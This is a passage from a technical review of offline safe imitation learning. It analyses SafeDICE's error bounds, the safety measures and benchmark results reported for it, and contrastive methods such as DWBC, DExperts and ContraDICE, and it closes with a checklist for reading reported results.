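| Unsafe, d_N | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled, d_U | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
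| Target, with α̂ = 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rule overestimates the share by 0.06, and the target differs from preferred behaviour by 0.05. As before, the error is in the safe direction.

This holds more generally. If C_P and C_N are the average costs per step of preferred and unsafe behaviour, the target's average cost is

C_P − [m/(1 − m)](C_N − C_P).

With exact ratios, the target never has a higher cost than preferred behaviour, because unsafe behaviour has a higher cost by definition. But a particular hazard can still be more common in the target than in preferred behaviour. Anything that preferred drivers do and flagged drivers never do becomes 1/(1 − m) times as frequent, an increase of 11 per cent when m is 0.1. For example, if preferred drivers sometimes brake too hard and flagged drivers never brake, the target includes more hard braking.

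Removing too much can also hurt performance. The same formula applies to reward, so if the unsafe drivers are faster than the preferred drivers, the target is slower than both.

The size of the error cannot be determined from the data. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* explains that if one share fits the two datasets, every smaller share does too. The unlabelled row in the table is equally consistent with an unsafe share of 0.2 and preferred drivers who turn unsafely 32.5 per cent of the time. SafeDICE would build the same target in either case, but the target would be 0.16 from preferred behaviour instead of 0.05. Seo and colleagues call the share "notoriously hard to identify" and avoid estimating it in DexDICE, where they only rank state-action pairs by a density ratio and set a threshold.

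### How small is ε?

Two drivers can behave very differently without ε being small, as the two-action case shows. ε also depends on how much each driver's behaviour varies. Blanchard and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, where the ratio of the wider curve to the narrower one gets close to zero only if their centres are far apart. Suppose preferred drivers approach a junction at an average of 30 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 10, and unsafe drivers at 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The ratio of the preferred drivers' curve to the unsafe drivers' curve is lowest at about 57 miles per hour, where it is 0.035. It rises again at higher speeds because the preferred drivers' speeds vary more.

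Jang and colleagues do not estimate ε for their benchmarks, but their published average costs give an upper bound on it. In the walking task, preferred runs incur 15 per cent as much cost as unsafe runs, so they must visit at least one costly step at most 15 per cent as often. This means m is at most 0.15, counting visits without discounting. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 0.30 for the four-legged robot, 0.23 for the cart and pole, and 0.13 and 0.07 for the two navigation tasks. The true values could be much lower.

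The last of these ceilings also limits how much the rule can reduce performance. In that task, where a robot must press a series of buttons, preferred runs earn an average reward of 8.3 and unsafe runs 21.9. With m at its ceiling of 0.07, the target would earn about 13 per cent less than the preferred runs. In the walking task the two kinds of run earn the same, so removing too much does not lower the average reward.

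A practitioner could get a similar upper bound on ε from any event that is easy to count. If reviewers find that preferred drivers run red lights in 1 of 200 trips and flagged drivers in 60 of 100, ε is at most about 0.008, assuming trips of similar length and ignoring sampling error. Unlike SafeDICE itself, this calculation requires some trips that reviewers have identified as preferred.

### From distance to cost

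A total variation distance can be converted into a limit on added cost. A policy's expected discounted cost is Σ d(s,a)c(s,a)/(1 − γ). If its visits are within δ of preferred behaviour, the worst case is that a fraction δ of them has moved from steps that cost nothing to steps with the highest possible cost, c_max. The expected discounted cost therefore rises by at most

δ·c_max/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for each violation, the discounted cost can increase by at most 1, and its highest possible value is 100. An increase of 1 could mean a violation on the first step of every run, or nearly three violations per run around step 100, where each is discounted to a little over a third.

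For SafeDICE's target with exact ratios, this bound is too pessimistic because the error lowers the cost. The conversion matters more for the other errors, which can raise or lower the cost. It also only compares the policy's cost with that of preferred behaviour, so if the preferred drivers are already close to the cost limit, even a small increase could take the policy over it.

Rare catastrophes are a problem for any guarantee of this kind. With γ = 0.99, a single step at time 300 makes up about 0.0005 of a run's discounted visits. A policy that hits a pedestrian at that step in every run, and otherwise drives exactly as a preferred driver would, is within 0.0005 of preferred behaviour in total variation. Dropping the discount helps only a little. In runs of 1,000 steps, limiting such accidents to one run in a thousand would require a distance of at most one in a million. Nobody could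 establish a distance that small from a few thousand recordings using total variation alone.

Assigning a higher cost to catastrophes doesn't fix this. If a collision has a cost of 1,000 instead of 1, c_max also rises to 1,000, and a distance of 0.01 then allows the expected discounted cost to increase by 1,000.

### Errors between the target and the trained policy

The proof covers only the formula for the target distribution and assumes exact density ratios, although the proposition refers to the distribution obtained "by optimizing" SafeDICE's objective. In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratios, an optimiser approximates the best weights, and a cloned policy approximates the behaviour those weights describe. Each step can move the policy further from preferred behaviour, and in the worst case these deviations add up.

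Discriminator error can reverse the safe direction of the rule. If α̂ is below the true share, unsafe visits remain in the target, and its distance from preferred behaviour is

[(α − α̂)/(1 − α̂)] × D_TV(d_P, d_N).

In the original corridor example, where preferred drivers always turn safely, the true share is 0.4 and D_TV(d_P, d_N) is 0.5. An estimate of 0.3 gives a distance of 0.07 and adds about 7 to the discounted cost. Keeping the increase below 1 requires an estimate of at least 0.388. Garg and colleagues' counting estimator was that accurate, on average, in only one of its three tests.

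The proposition does not depend on the number of recordings, so it cannot be used to determine how many flagged runs are enough. The theorem for DexDICE does allow for discriminator error and a finite sample.

The optimiser also has to be highly accurate. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between a policy's visits and the target by √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence of the visits from the target. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 this way, K must be at most 0.0002. SafeDICE's training loss does not measure K for the cloned policy, because the loss contains no policy.

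Cloning errors can build up over a run. With γ = 0.99, the occupancy measure describes runs that last 100 steps on average. If the cloned policy departs from the target policy's action once in 10,000 steps, and each departure changes everything that follows, about 1 per cent of its visits can differ, which could add 1 to the discounted cost.

The published results suggest that these errors matter more than the error the proposition covers. Jang and colleagues generated their unlabelled data from one preferred and one unsafe policy per task, so the mixture assumption holds by construction. With exact ratios, the target's cost would be no higher than that of the preferred runs. The trained policies had higher costs in all five tasks. Their average cost was 69 in the walking task, compared with 56 for preferred runs, and 71 in the button task, compared with 12. Errors in estimation, optimisation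 and cloning must account for the difference, though the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

### When the flagged recordings show a different mix of unsafe behaviour

The proof uses the same d_N for the flagged recordings and for the unsafe part of the unlabelled data. If the two differ, α̂ can be too low even with exact ratios. In the earlier example where a camera catches red-light turns more often than turns across the pavement, the rule gives a share of 0.25 instead of 0.4. Preferred drivers never make either turn, so ε is zero and, according to the proposition, the target would be perfect. The actual distance is 0.1, enough to add 10 to the discounted cost.

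The size of the problem depends on how different the two mixes are. Suppose one unsafe route makes up a fraction q of the hidden unsafe trips and a larger fraction p of the flagged ones. The subtraction stops when it has removed that route completely, at α̂ = αq/p. The other route then has a remaining weight of α(1 − q/p) before rescaling, which is zero only if p and q are equal.

That makes Jang and colleagues' gridworld test of such a mismatch hard to interpret. They report that SafeDICE avoided both unsafe routes. But by the calculation above, if each route has steps of its own that preferred behaviour avoids, exact ratios would have left some of the route flagged less often in the target.

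One explanation is that the remaining probability was too small to see in the paper's drawing of the policy. The paper does not give the proportions used, but if 40 per cent of the unlabelled trips were unsafe, with the two routes equally common among them, and the flagged trips were split 60 to 40 between the routes, the policy would take the less flagged route on 10 per cent of its trips, which would appear as a faint arrow. The other possibility is that errors in the estimated ratios happened to help. Either way, the test does not show that SafeDICE corrects for a mismatch in general. Repeating it with several known splits and measuring how often the policy takes each route would show whether it does.

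Unsafe behaviour that varies in severity causes a similar problem. Suppose 60 per cent of the unlabelled trips are safe, and four groups of 10 per cent each exceed the speed limit, by 10, 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour respectively. If the flagged recordings show only the fastest group, α̂ is 0.1. SafeDICE removes that group and keeps the other three, so about 33 per cent of the policy's trips still break the limit, compared with 40 per cent in the unlabelled data.

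Burnwal and colleagues found a similar result when they tested SafeDICE on six simulated tasks whose unlabelled runs had a wide range of costs. On most tasks, it performed about as well as plain cloning. They attribute this to the assumption that runs fall into two kinds. The speeding example supports this explanation, but a single overconfident discriminator output would also push α̂ towards zero and make SafeDICE behave like cloning. Reporting α̂ for each task would help distinguish the two explanations.

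## Measuring whether the learned policy is safe

SafeDICE's guarantee does not extend to the trained policy, so evidence that the policy is safe has to come from running it. Researchers do this in a simulator that charges a cost for every unsafe step. Jang and colleagues report four measures:

- normalised return, which is the average total reward per run, rescaled so that competent performance scores near 100 in most of their tasks
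- average cost per run
- violation rate, the share of runs whose cost exceeds a limit
- worst-10% cost, the average cost of the costliest tenth of runs, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The table applies these measures to five invented policies, with a cost limit of 100 per run.

| Policy | Return | Average cost | Violation rate | Worst-10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
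| Every run costs 90 | 100 | 90 | 0% | 90 |
| Every run costs 110 | 100 | 110 | 100% | 110 |
| One run in 10 costs 500, the rest 0 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 500 |
| One run in 100 costs 1,000, the rest 50 | 100 | 59.5 | 1% | 145 |

Average cost ranks the fourth policy above the second, even though a tenth of the fourth policy's runs have costs five times the limit. The violation rate makes the third policy look far worse than the fourth because it ignores how far each run exceeds the limit. Worst-10% cost reveals the fourth policy's severe violations, but it understates the rare disaster in the fifth by averaging it with nine ordinary runs.

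Measuring return helps catch policies that are safe because they do nothing. For example, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called CPQ on nine simulated driving tasks. Its average cost was 6 per cent of the limit, but its average reward was slightly below the lowest on record for those tasks.

All the safety measures miss any unsafe behaviour that the cost function misses. They also don't record when violations happen. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) found that violations in a cart-and-pole task cluster at certain moments as the cart swings back and forth, a pattern that a total per run does not show.

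### SafeDICE's five tasks

Three of the tasks come from the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated environments described in a 2020 paper. In Cartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within part of its track. In Walker and Quadruped, a two-legged and a four-legged robot have to walk without moving their joints too fast. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test at every step, and a safety coefficient between 0 (strictest) and 1 sets how strict the test is. Jang and colleagues used 0.2 for Cartpole and Walker and 0.35 for Quadruped.

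The other two tasks, Goal and Button, come from Safety Gym. A small robot moves to a series of positions or presses a series of buttons, and it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard or touches an obstacle.

For each task, Jang and colleagues trained one policy to take cost into account and another to ignore it, then recorded runs from both. (They twice confuse the two policies in the paper's text on the Safety Gym tasks, but the table of costs shows which is which.) The learner received 10 runs labelled unsafe on Walker, 80 on Cartpole and 50 on each other task, along with 5,000 unlabelled runs on Cartpole and 2,000 on each other task. Jang and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 500 runs.

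The SafeDICE paper compares its method with plain behaviour cloning and three methods that use the flagged runs: DWBC, which uses a classifier to weight the data for cloning; PPL, which learns a reward by ranking unlabelled runs above flagged ones; and DExperts, which lowers the probability of flagged actions. It also includes COptiDICE, trained on data with the true rewards and costs. The table gives the average cost per run, with the violation rate in brackets.

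| | Walker | Quadruped | Cartpole | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred recordings | 56.1 | 97.0 | 72.0 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| Unsafe recordings | 377.6 | 323.6 | 316.8 | 108.0 | 166.1 |
| Cloning | 152.3 (22%) | 178.1 (38%) | 184.4 (48%) | 51.5 (38%) | 98.2 (49%) |
| DWBC | 105.6 (11%) | 167.2 (34%) | 190.0 (47%) | 48.0 (31%) | 96.3 (47%) |
| PPL | 128.5 (17%) | 169.9 (35%) | 229.8 (48%) | 52.3 (37%) | 100.0 (50%) |
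| DExperts | 173.2 (27%) | 178.8 (38%) | 186.2 (48%) | 50.8 (36%) | 97.3 (49%) |
| SafeDICE | 68.9 (0%) | 148.2 (24%) | 154.9 (34%) | 39.5 (21%) | 70.7 (30%) |
| COptiDICE, with true costs | 77.9 (1%) | 130.2 (16%) | 97.6 (6%) | 48.8 (32%) | 111.1 (58%) |

Among the methods without cost labels, SafeDICE had the lowest average cost and the lowest violation rate in every task. Jang and colleagues used the best-performing of eight settings for each of DWBC and DExperts, which favoured those two methods. SafeDICE's smallest lead in average cost was on Goal, where it scored 39.5 against DWBC's 48.0, with standard errors of 0.9 and 1.8, and even that gap is too large to attribute to chance variation between seeds.

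### How close SafeDICE gets to the preferred runs

Beating plain cloning is a low bar. A more demanding measure is how much of the distance from cloning to the preferred recordings SafeDICE covers:

(cloning's cost − SafeDICE's cost) / (cloning's cost − preferred cost).

On Walker this ratio is 83.4/96.1, or 87 per cent, compared with 37 per cent on Quadruped, 32 per cent on both Goal and Button, and 26 per cent on Cartpole. Walker is the exception, yet Jang and colleagues ran most of their additional experiments on it. It isn't obvious why Walker went so well, since Quadruped has the same kind of constraint and five times as many flagged runs.

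The other two measures help to show what the remaining failures look like.

| | Walker | Quadruped | Cartpole | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, cloning | 98.4 | 100.2 | 100.2 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Return, SafeDICE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 71.5 |
| Return, COptiDICE | 98.1 | 87.4 | 108.0 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Worst-10% cost, cloning | 531.1 | 328.1 | 392.8 | 109.7 | 220.9 |
| Worst-10% cost, SafeDICE | 124.5 | 308.7 | 404.2 | 93.4 | 185.6 |
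| Worst-10% cost, COptiDICE | 159.9 | 263.4 | 183.6 | 107.3 | 238.5 |

On Quadruped, the tenth of SafeDICE's runs with the highest costs averaged 309, close to the 324 for the unsafe recordings. If each run resembled either an average preferred run or an average unsafe one, SafeDICE's average cost of 148 would mean that 23 per cent of its runs were unsafe. The measured violation rate was 24 per cent. The same calculation for Cartpole gives 34 per cent, matching the measured rate. In these two tasks, SafeDICE seems to have produced fewer unsafe runs than cloning did, but its unsafe runs were about as bad as the recorded ones.

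The lower return on Button is harder to interpret. The preferred demonstrations for this task earn much less reward than the unsafe ones, so a policy that copies preferred behaviour should also earn less. Jang and colleagues call the drop desirable for this reason. But a less skilled policy would also earn less, so return on this task can't be used to distinguish safer behaviour from poorer skill.

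### Does the policy satisfy the constraint?

The abstract of the SafeDICE paper says that the method "learns a more safe policy that satisfies the cost constraint". The results support the claim that the policy is safer, but in four of the five tasks, between 21 and 34 per cent of runs broke the cost limit.

The second half could still be true in a weaker sense, since a policy can meet a limit on expected cost while many individual runs exceed it. The paper gives no numerical cost limit for any task, so readers can't check this. The safety coefficient determines which steps count as violations, not how many a run may contain. On Walker, the costliest tenth of SafeDICE's runs averaged 124.5 and almost none of its runs exceeded the limit, so the limit is probably above 125, more than twice the average cost of the preferred recordings.

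Jang and colleagues argue that SafeDICE's worst-10% cost on Cartpole is no better than cloning's because some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. Their own COptiDICE results count against this explanation. COptiDICE broke the limit in only 6 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for SafeDICE, and its worst-10% cost was 184, compared with 404. If both methods faced the same mix of starting positions, bad starts can account for at most about 6 of SafeDICE's 34 percentage points. COptiDICE also earned the highest return on this task, so it did not achieve its lower violation rate by sacrificing task performance.

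### What the comparison with COptiDICE is worth

Jang and colleagues call COptiDICE an oracle because it has the reward and cost of every step. They conclude that SafeDICE is competitive with it and sometimes better. SafeDICE had lower average costs than COptiDICE on Walker, Goal and Button, which is impressive for a method with so few labels.

But COptiDICE is a weak oracle. On Button it broke the limit in 58 per cent of runs, compared with 49 per cent for plain cloning. One likely reason is that optimisation favours policies whose cost it underestimates, a problem Lee and colleagues identified in their own method. The unsafe runs on Button also earn far more reward, so maximising reward strongly favours copying them whenever the cost estimate is too low.

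Other tests of COptiDICE support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues gave it the true costs on 38 tasks, and it kept its average cost under the limit on only 8. A policy cloned from only the recordings that met the limit stayed under it on 31. Comparing SafeDICE with that baseline, or with the preferred recordings themselves, would better show how safe a policy the data could support.

### Fewer unsafe labels

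Flagged runs may be scarce, so Jang and colleagues repeated the Walker test with 50, 20, 10 and 5 of them. They report that SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number fell. PPL did about as well as SafeDICE with 50 flagged runs but did worse with fewer. DWBC's performance changed little and was worse than SafeDICE's at every number.

This is useful evidence that a few labels can be enough when they are representative. But all the flagged runs came from one policy, so five of them could show most of what that policy does wrong. Five crash recordings from five different drivers would probably cover much less of the unsafe behaviour in a real driving log. Jang and colleagues also ran this test only on the task where SafeDICE does best.

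### How the construction of the data shapes the result

Jang and colleagues recorded one safe and one unsafe policy per task, and the average cost of an unsafe run is between 3 and 14 times that of a safe run. Judging by the cost of the cloned policies, unsafe behaviour makes up roughly 30 per cent of the Walker recordings and 56 per cent of the Button recordings.

Real logs may look quite different. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) expects safety violations to be very rare in the logs of a working system. If 1 per cent of runs were unsafe, a clone might break the limit about 1 per cent of the time, and showing that another method halves this rate would take roughly 4,700 test runs of each policy. (This assumes the conventional 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.)

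Many later papers use the DSRL benchmark, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 simulated runs from 38 tasks in robot control and driving. The team trained policies under many cost limits, then thinned out groups of similar runs so that the data covers a wide range of costs and rewards. Liu and colleagues designed DSRL for methods that use the reward and cost of every step. Researchers who use it for imitation remove those numbers and decide for themselves which runs count as unsafe.

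In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal and colleagues took runs with above-average rewards, labelled the quarter with the highest costs unsafe and the quarter with the lowest costs preferred, and left out the rest. In their version of the Walker task, the preferred runs had an average cost of 12, compared with 325 for the unsafe runs. Their later paper, *OSIL*, instead uses unlabelled runs that all earn high rewards but vary in cost. Seo and colleagues also divide DSRL runs by reward and cost thresholds, and acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of thresholds.

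The cost limit used for testing matters as much as the one used for sorting the data. Liu and colleagues test each task of the Safety Gymnasium family, a successor to Safety Gym, with limits of 20, 40 and 80. In Jang and colleagues' results on Goal, the average cost is 39.5 for SafeDICE and 51.5 for cloning. Both would fail at a limit of 20 and pass at 80, but only SafeDICE would pass at 40.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits vary between deployments, and most offline safe methods train for a single preset limit. SafeDICE does not take a limit as input. How cautious its policy is depends on the demonstrations, so getting a stricter policy requires labelling more of them as unsafe and retraining.

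### Normalised costs and averages

DSRL reports cost as a fraction of the limit, so a score below 1 counts as safe. Liu and colleagues average this score over the three limits. A policy with a cost of 30 in every run would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against limits of 20, 40 and 80, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe even though its cost is 50% above the strictest limit.

Averaging over tasks can hide failures too. Cloning only safe recordings averaged a score of 0.58 across the nine driving tasks, but scored 3.25 on one of them. The choice of simulator can also change the outcome. Liu and colleagues found that many methods exceeded the limit on one simulator's circling tasks but not on almost identical tasks in another. They attribute the difference to the first simulator's longer runs.

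*SafeMIL* uses a different scale, on which zero is the cost of a COptiDICE policy, so the result depends on how safe COptiDICE is. On Button, plain cloning scored −10.7, which counts as safe by this standard, but the fifth of its runs with the highest costs averaged 85 above the COptiDICE reference.

"Violation rate" also has more than one meaning. Jang and colleagues use it for the share of runs that exceed a cost limit. Seo and colleagues, in a test with a real robot, use it for the share of time steps spent too close to an obstacle. A rate of 1 per cent in the second sense could mean that every 100-step run includes one step too close to an obstacle.

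### A checklist for reported results

- Find the cost limit as a number, and check whether it applies to each run or to the average. Without it, a claim that the policy satisfies the constraint cannot be checked.
- Check whether the violation rate counts runs or steps, and what zero means on any normalised scale.
- Compare the policy's cost with that of the preferred recordings as well as with cloning, and work out how much of the gap it closes.
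- Compare its return with what the preferred recordings earn. A much lower return suggests that the policy is failing at the task, and a much higher one may mean that it is copying unsafe runs.
- Divide 3 by the number of test runs. If none of them broke the limit, this is roughly the highest violation rate that the test leaves plausible: 0.6 per cent for 500 runs, but 6 per cent for 50.
- Look at each task and each random seed separately where possible. A team deploys one policy, not the average of five.
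- Find out how the researchers separated safe from unsafe runs, what they did with borderline ones, and what share of the unlabelled data was unsafe.
- Check whether anyone chose settings or a stopping point by running the policies, which would not be possible where a test run is dangerous.

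## Contrasting good and bad demonstrations

SafeDICE removes unsafe behaviour from the imitation target and then imitates what is left. Contrastive methods keep the unsafe recordings in the training objective and push the policy away from them, with a strength set by the repulsion weight ρ. A badly chosen weight can leave the unsafe behaviour in place or ruin the policy.

### Weighted cloning and anti-experts

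Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) originally used a small set of expert recordings and a large unlabelled set. Its discriminator D estimates how likely a recorded pair is to be expert behaviour. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives the loss that D minimises:

η E_E[−ln D] + E_U[−ln(1 − D)] − η E_E[−ln(1 − D)],

where E_E and E_U are averages over the expert and unlabelled data, and η is a guess at the expert share of the unlabelled data. The second term trains D to treat every unlabelled pair as non-expert, which is wrong for the expert pairs among them. The third term cancels that error if η is right.

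Jang and colleagues tested a variant that replaces the expert recordings with ones flagged as unsafe, so η becomes a guess at the unsafe share. If the estimates are exact, the variant learns the same policy as SafeDICE with α set to η, so too low a guess leaves some unsafe behaviour in the policy. In the corridor example, where the true share is 0.4, a policy learned with η set to 0.1 still takes the unsafe turn on 33 per cent of trips.

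Guessing η too high leaves the loss with no lower bound. With η = 0.6, the third term subtracts 0.3 at the unsafe turn, but only 0.2 of the unlabelled visits are there, so the loss falls without limit as D approaches 1 at that turn. A network can keep lowering its loss by pushing this output closer to 1, which may distort its outputs for similar but safe pairs. On the walking task, Jang and colleagues found that performance was very sensitive to η and that training was sometimes unstable.

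Even with the right η, the discriminator D may not estimate a ratio of visits, because its inputs include the current policy's action probabilities. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* points out that these inputs remove the guarantee that it does.

*DExperts* (2021) comes from text generation. It combines a language model with two others, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text such as toxic comments. Each model gives every possible next word a score, and the method adds ρ times the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's scores to the original model's score. In terms of probabilities, the result is proportional to

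p × (p⁺/p⁻)^ρ,

where p, p⁺ and p⁻ come from the original model, the expert and the anti-expert. With ρ = 0.5, a word that is four times as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert has its probability halved, before rescaling.

Jang and colleagues had no expert, so they adapted the idea in two ways. For small gridworlds, they cloned the unlabelled and flagged recordings separately and subtracted one policy from the other, π_U − ρπ_N. The weight ρ is the same in every state, although unsafe drivers may be common on some roads and rare on others. Suppose unsafe drivers make up 40 per cent of traffic overall but 80 per cent on one road, where they always speed and preferred drivers never do. Subtracting with ρ = 0.4 leaves 0.4 for speeding and 0.2 for driving normally, so the policy speeds there two-thirds of the time.

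For continuous control, they trained a single policy to maximise

E_U[ln π(a|s)] − ρE_N[ln π(a|s)],

where E_N is an average over the flagged recordings. This is the same as cloning d_U − ρd_N. If ρ equals the true unsafe share, the exact solution is the preferred policy, as it is for SafeDICE. If ρ is any higher in the corridor example, the objective rises without limit as the probability of the unsafe turn approaches zero.

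With real recordings, this can happen at any positive ρ. Flagged positions and speeds almost never exactly match unlabelled ones, so a flexible network can keep lowering the probability of the flagged actions with little effect elsewhere. This may explain why Jang and colleagues found that the method was very sensitive to its weight and easily collapsed into abnormal behaviour when there were few flagged runs.

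### Why SafeDICE avoids a negative KL term

Repulsion can also act on visits instead of action probabilities. The version that Jang and colleagues rejected minimises

−D_KL(d‖d_N) + k D_KL(d‖d_U),

where k is a positive weight. Because KL divergence has no upper bound, the first term can go to minus infinity.

In the corridor example, the unsafe drivers never make the safe turn, so D_KL(d‖d_N) is infinite for any policy that ever makes it. A policy that turns safely on one trip in a million and one that always does both score minus infinity, so the objective does not favour the safer one.

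### ContraDICE's objective

ContraDICE, the method in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, uses a negative KL term but combines it with good examples. If d_G and d_B are the occupancy measures of the good and bad demonstrations, it minimises

D_KL(d‖d_G) − ρD_KL(d‖d_B), subject to the flow constraint.

The difference between two convex functions is not usually convex, but here part of it cancels. Expanding both divergences gives

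(1 − ρ) Σ d ln d − Σ d ln d_G + ρ Σ d ln d_B.

The second and third terms are linear in d. The function d ln d is convex, so the whole expression is convex as long as 1 − ρ ≥ 0, that is, ρ ≤ 1. With most other divergences, the terms do not cancel in this way, so the proof is specific to KL.

The next step introduces the unlabelled data, to which ContraDICE adds the good recordings. Writing d_U for this combined set, the objective becomes

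(1 − ρ)D_KL(d‖d_U) − Σ d(s,a)Ψ(s,a), where Ψ = ln(d_G/d_U) − ρ ln(d_B/d_U).

Ψ acts as a reward. Its first term is the reward that DemoDICE uses, and its second term penalises behaviour that is more common in the bad data than in d_U. Two discriminators estimate the two ratios. At ρ = 1 the KL term disappears, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning with reward Ψ.

Contrasting good and bad demonstrations is useful when the good demonstrators are imperfect. Suppose good drivers turn unsafely on 10 per cent of trips, bad drivers on 90 per cent, and bad drivers make 40 per cent of the trips in d_U. With ρ = 0.5, Ψ is 0 for the corridor, 1.32 for the safe turn and −1.82 for the unsafe one. The best policy turns unsafely on 0.14 per cent of trips, far less often than the good drivers.

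### Convexity does not provide a lower bound

A convex function need not have a minimum (−x has none), so the convexity proof does not resolve the objection that Jang and colleagues raised. If good drivers do something that bad drivers never do, then D_KL(d_G‖d_B) is infinite and the good policy scores minus infinity. This happens in the original corridor example, where good drivers always turn safely and bad drivers never do. A policy that makes both turns has no defined score, because both divergences are infinite.

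The objective has a finite minimum if everything the good drivers do has nonzero probability in the bad data. Real discriminators rarely output exactly zero, so training can usually proceed. But the reward for a safe action then depends on how small the discriminator's estimate of d_B/d_U is. With ρ = 0.5, lowering that estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million raises Ψ by 3.5, although both values mean that bad drivers almost never take that action.

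SafeDICE's subtraction doesn't have this problem, because its weights with exact ratios never exceed 1/(1 − α). ContraDICE's formula has no such ceiling.

### Contrast moves past the good policy

Without the flow constraint, one can solve for ContraDICE's target directly. Setting the derivative of the objective equal to a constant, so that the visits still add up to one, gives

d ∝ (d_G / d_B^ρ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

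In an example with a single state and two actions, where d_G = (0.6, 0.4), d_B = (0.8, 0.2) and ρ = 0.5, the formula becomes d_G²/d_B. This gives 0.45 and 0.8, which rescale to (0.36, 0.64). Good demonstrators take the first action more often than the second, but the target favours the second because bad demonstrators take the first even more often than good ones do. The effect depends strongly on ρ.

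| Repulsion weight, ρ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability of the first action | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

If the unlabelled data is a mixture of these two behaviours, subtracting the true share of bad visits recovers the good policy, (0.6, 0.4). SafeDICE's rule for choosing the share would do much worse here, because the good demonstrators also take every action that the bad ones take. The rule would subtract bad visits until the first action disappeared, leaving (0, 1).

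Whether moving past the good policy helps depends on why the two groups differ. In the example with imperfect drivers, it nearly eliminated a dangerous turn. But suppose good drivers take a main road on 90 per cent of trips and an equally safe side road on 10 per cent. Bad drivers take a dangerous shortcut on most trips, the main road on 10 per cent and the side road on 0.1 per cent. With ρ = 0.5, the policy takes the side road on 55 per cent of trips, only because bad drivers rarely use it.

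A similar distortion arises when trips end early. If good trips last ten steps and bad trips crash after five, each of the first five steps makes up 10 per cent of the good data but 20 per cent of the bad data, even if everyone drives those steps identically. Ψ then penalises the first half of the route. The flow constraint limits this effect, since a car can't reach the second half without driving the first, but the penalty could still favour another route.

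*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) similarly criticises methods that push the policy away from every step of a failed run, because many of those steps may be correct. Its method, CHALIDE, detects where a failed run diverges from successful behaviour and pushes the policy away only at those points. It therefore has to find the divergence points instead of weighting whole runs.

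### How ContraDICE trains

ContraDICE learns a function Q(s,a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s. A second function, V(s), summarises the values of the actions available in a state, and a setting β controls how strongly the policy favours high-value actions over the recorded ones. A lower β favours high values more strongly. The exact objective for Q contains

exp{[Ψ(s,a) − Q(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]] / (1 − ρ)}.

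As in SafeDICE, the exponential of a learned function can make training unstable. ContraDICE therefore uses the inequality eˣ ≥ 1 + x to replace the exact objective with a lower bound. Apart from a constant, the bound is

(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − E_U[δ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])], where δ = exp[Ψ/(1 − ρ)].

An exponential remains in δ, but δ depends only on the discriminators, so it stays fixed while Q is learned. It can still be very large. In the example with imperfect drivers, δ for the safe turn is 14 at ρ = 0.5 and about 10,000 at ρ = 0.8.

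The bound is convex in Q but has no minimum. Raising Q by one everywhere also raises V by one, which changes the bound by (1 − γ)(1 − Z), where Z is the average of δ over the data. Z is above 1 whenever the good and bad behaviour differ (it is 1.25 in the two-action example), so training could lower the bound without limit by raising Q everywhere. ContraDICE prevents this by adding half the square of Q(s,a) − γV(s′). The paper presents this term as a way to improve stability, but it is necessary for a minimum to exist.

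The added term also reveals what the algorithm computes. The published pseudocode holds V fixed while it updates Q, and the best Q is then

Q(s,a) = δ(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

This is ordinary value learning with δ as the reward. The update averages over next states correctly, so it avoids SafeDICE's bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. But it no longer solves the original matching problem, so little about the resulting policy follows from the convexity proof. The discriminators in the pseudocode also take only the next state as input, not the state and action, so they would not detect a dangerous action if the next state contained no evidence of it.

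ContraDICE extracts a policy by cloning recorded actions with weights exp(Q/β), whereas earlier methods use exp[(Q − V)/β]. The two are equivalent for a policy stored as a table, because only the relative weights of actions within a state matter. If the policy is a neural network, Q-weighting also gives more influence to high-value states. When V/β is higher by 3 in one state than in another, steps with the same Q − V count about 20 times as much in the first state.

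Q-weighting performed better in the experiments. The paper attributes this to relying on one learned function instead of two, though the extra influence of high-value states may also have helped. The linear bound also outperformed the exact objective, even after the researchers limited the exponent to between −7 and 7 to prevent numerical failures.

### What the 18 datasets test

The ContraDICE experiments use 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. The datasets cover four walking or running tasks, four tasks for a robotic hand and one kitchen task. Each method could use up to three sets of data: one expert run, 10 or 25 bad runs, and a large unlabelled set that combined a few expert runs with the data the bad runs came from. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means the benchmark's expert standard.

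| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with ρ = 0 | Good | 78.8 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC adapted to both labels | Good and bad | 9.2 |
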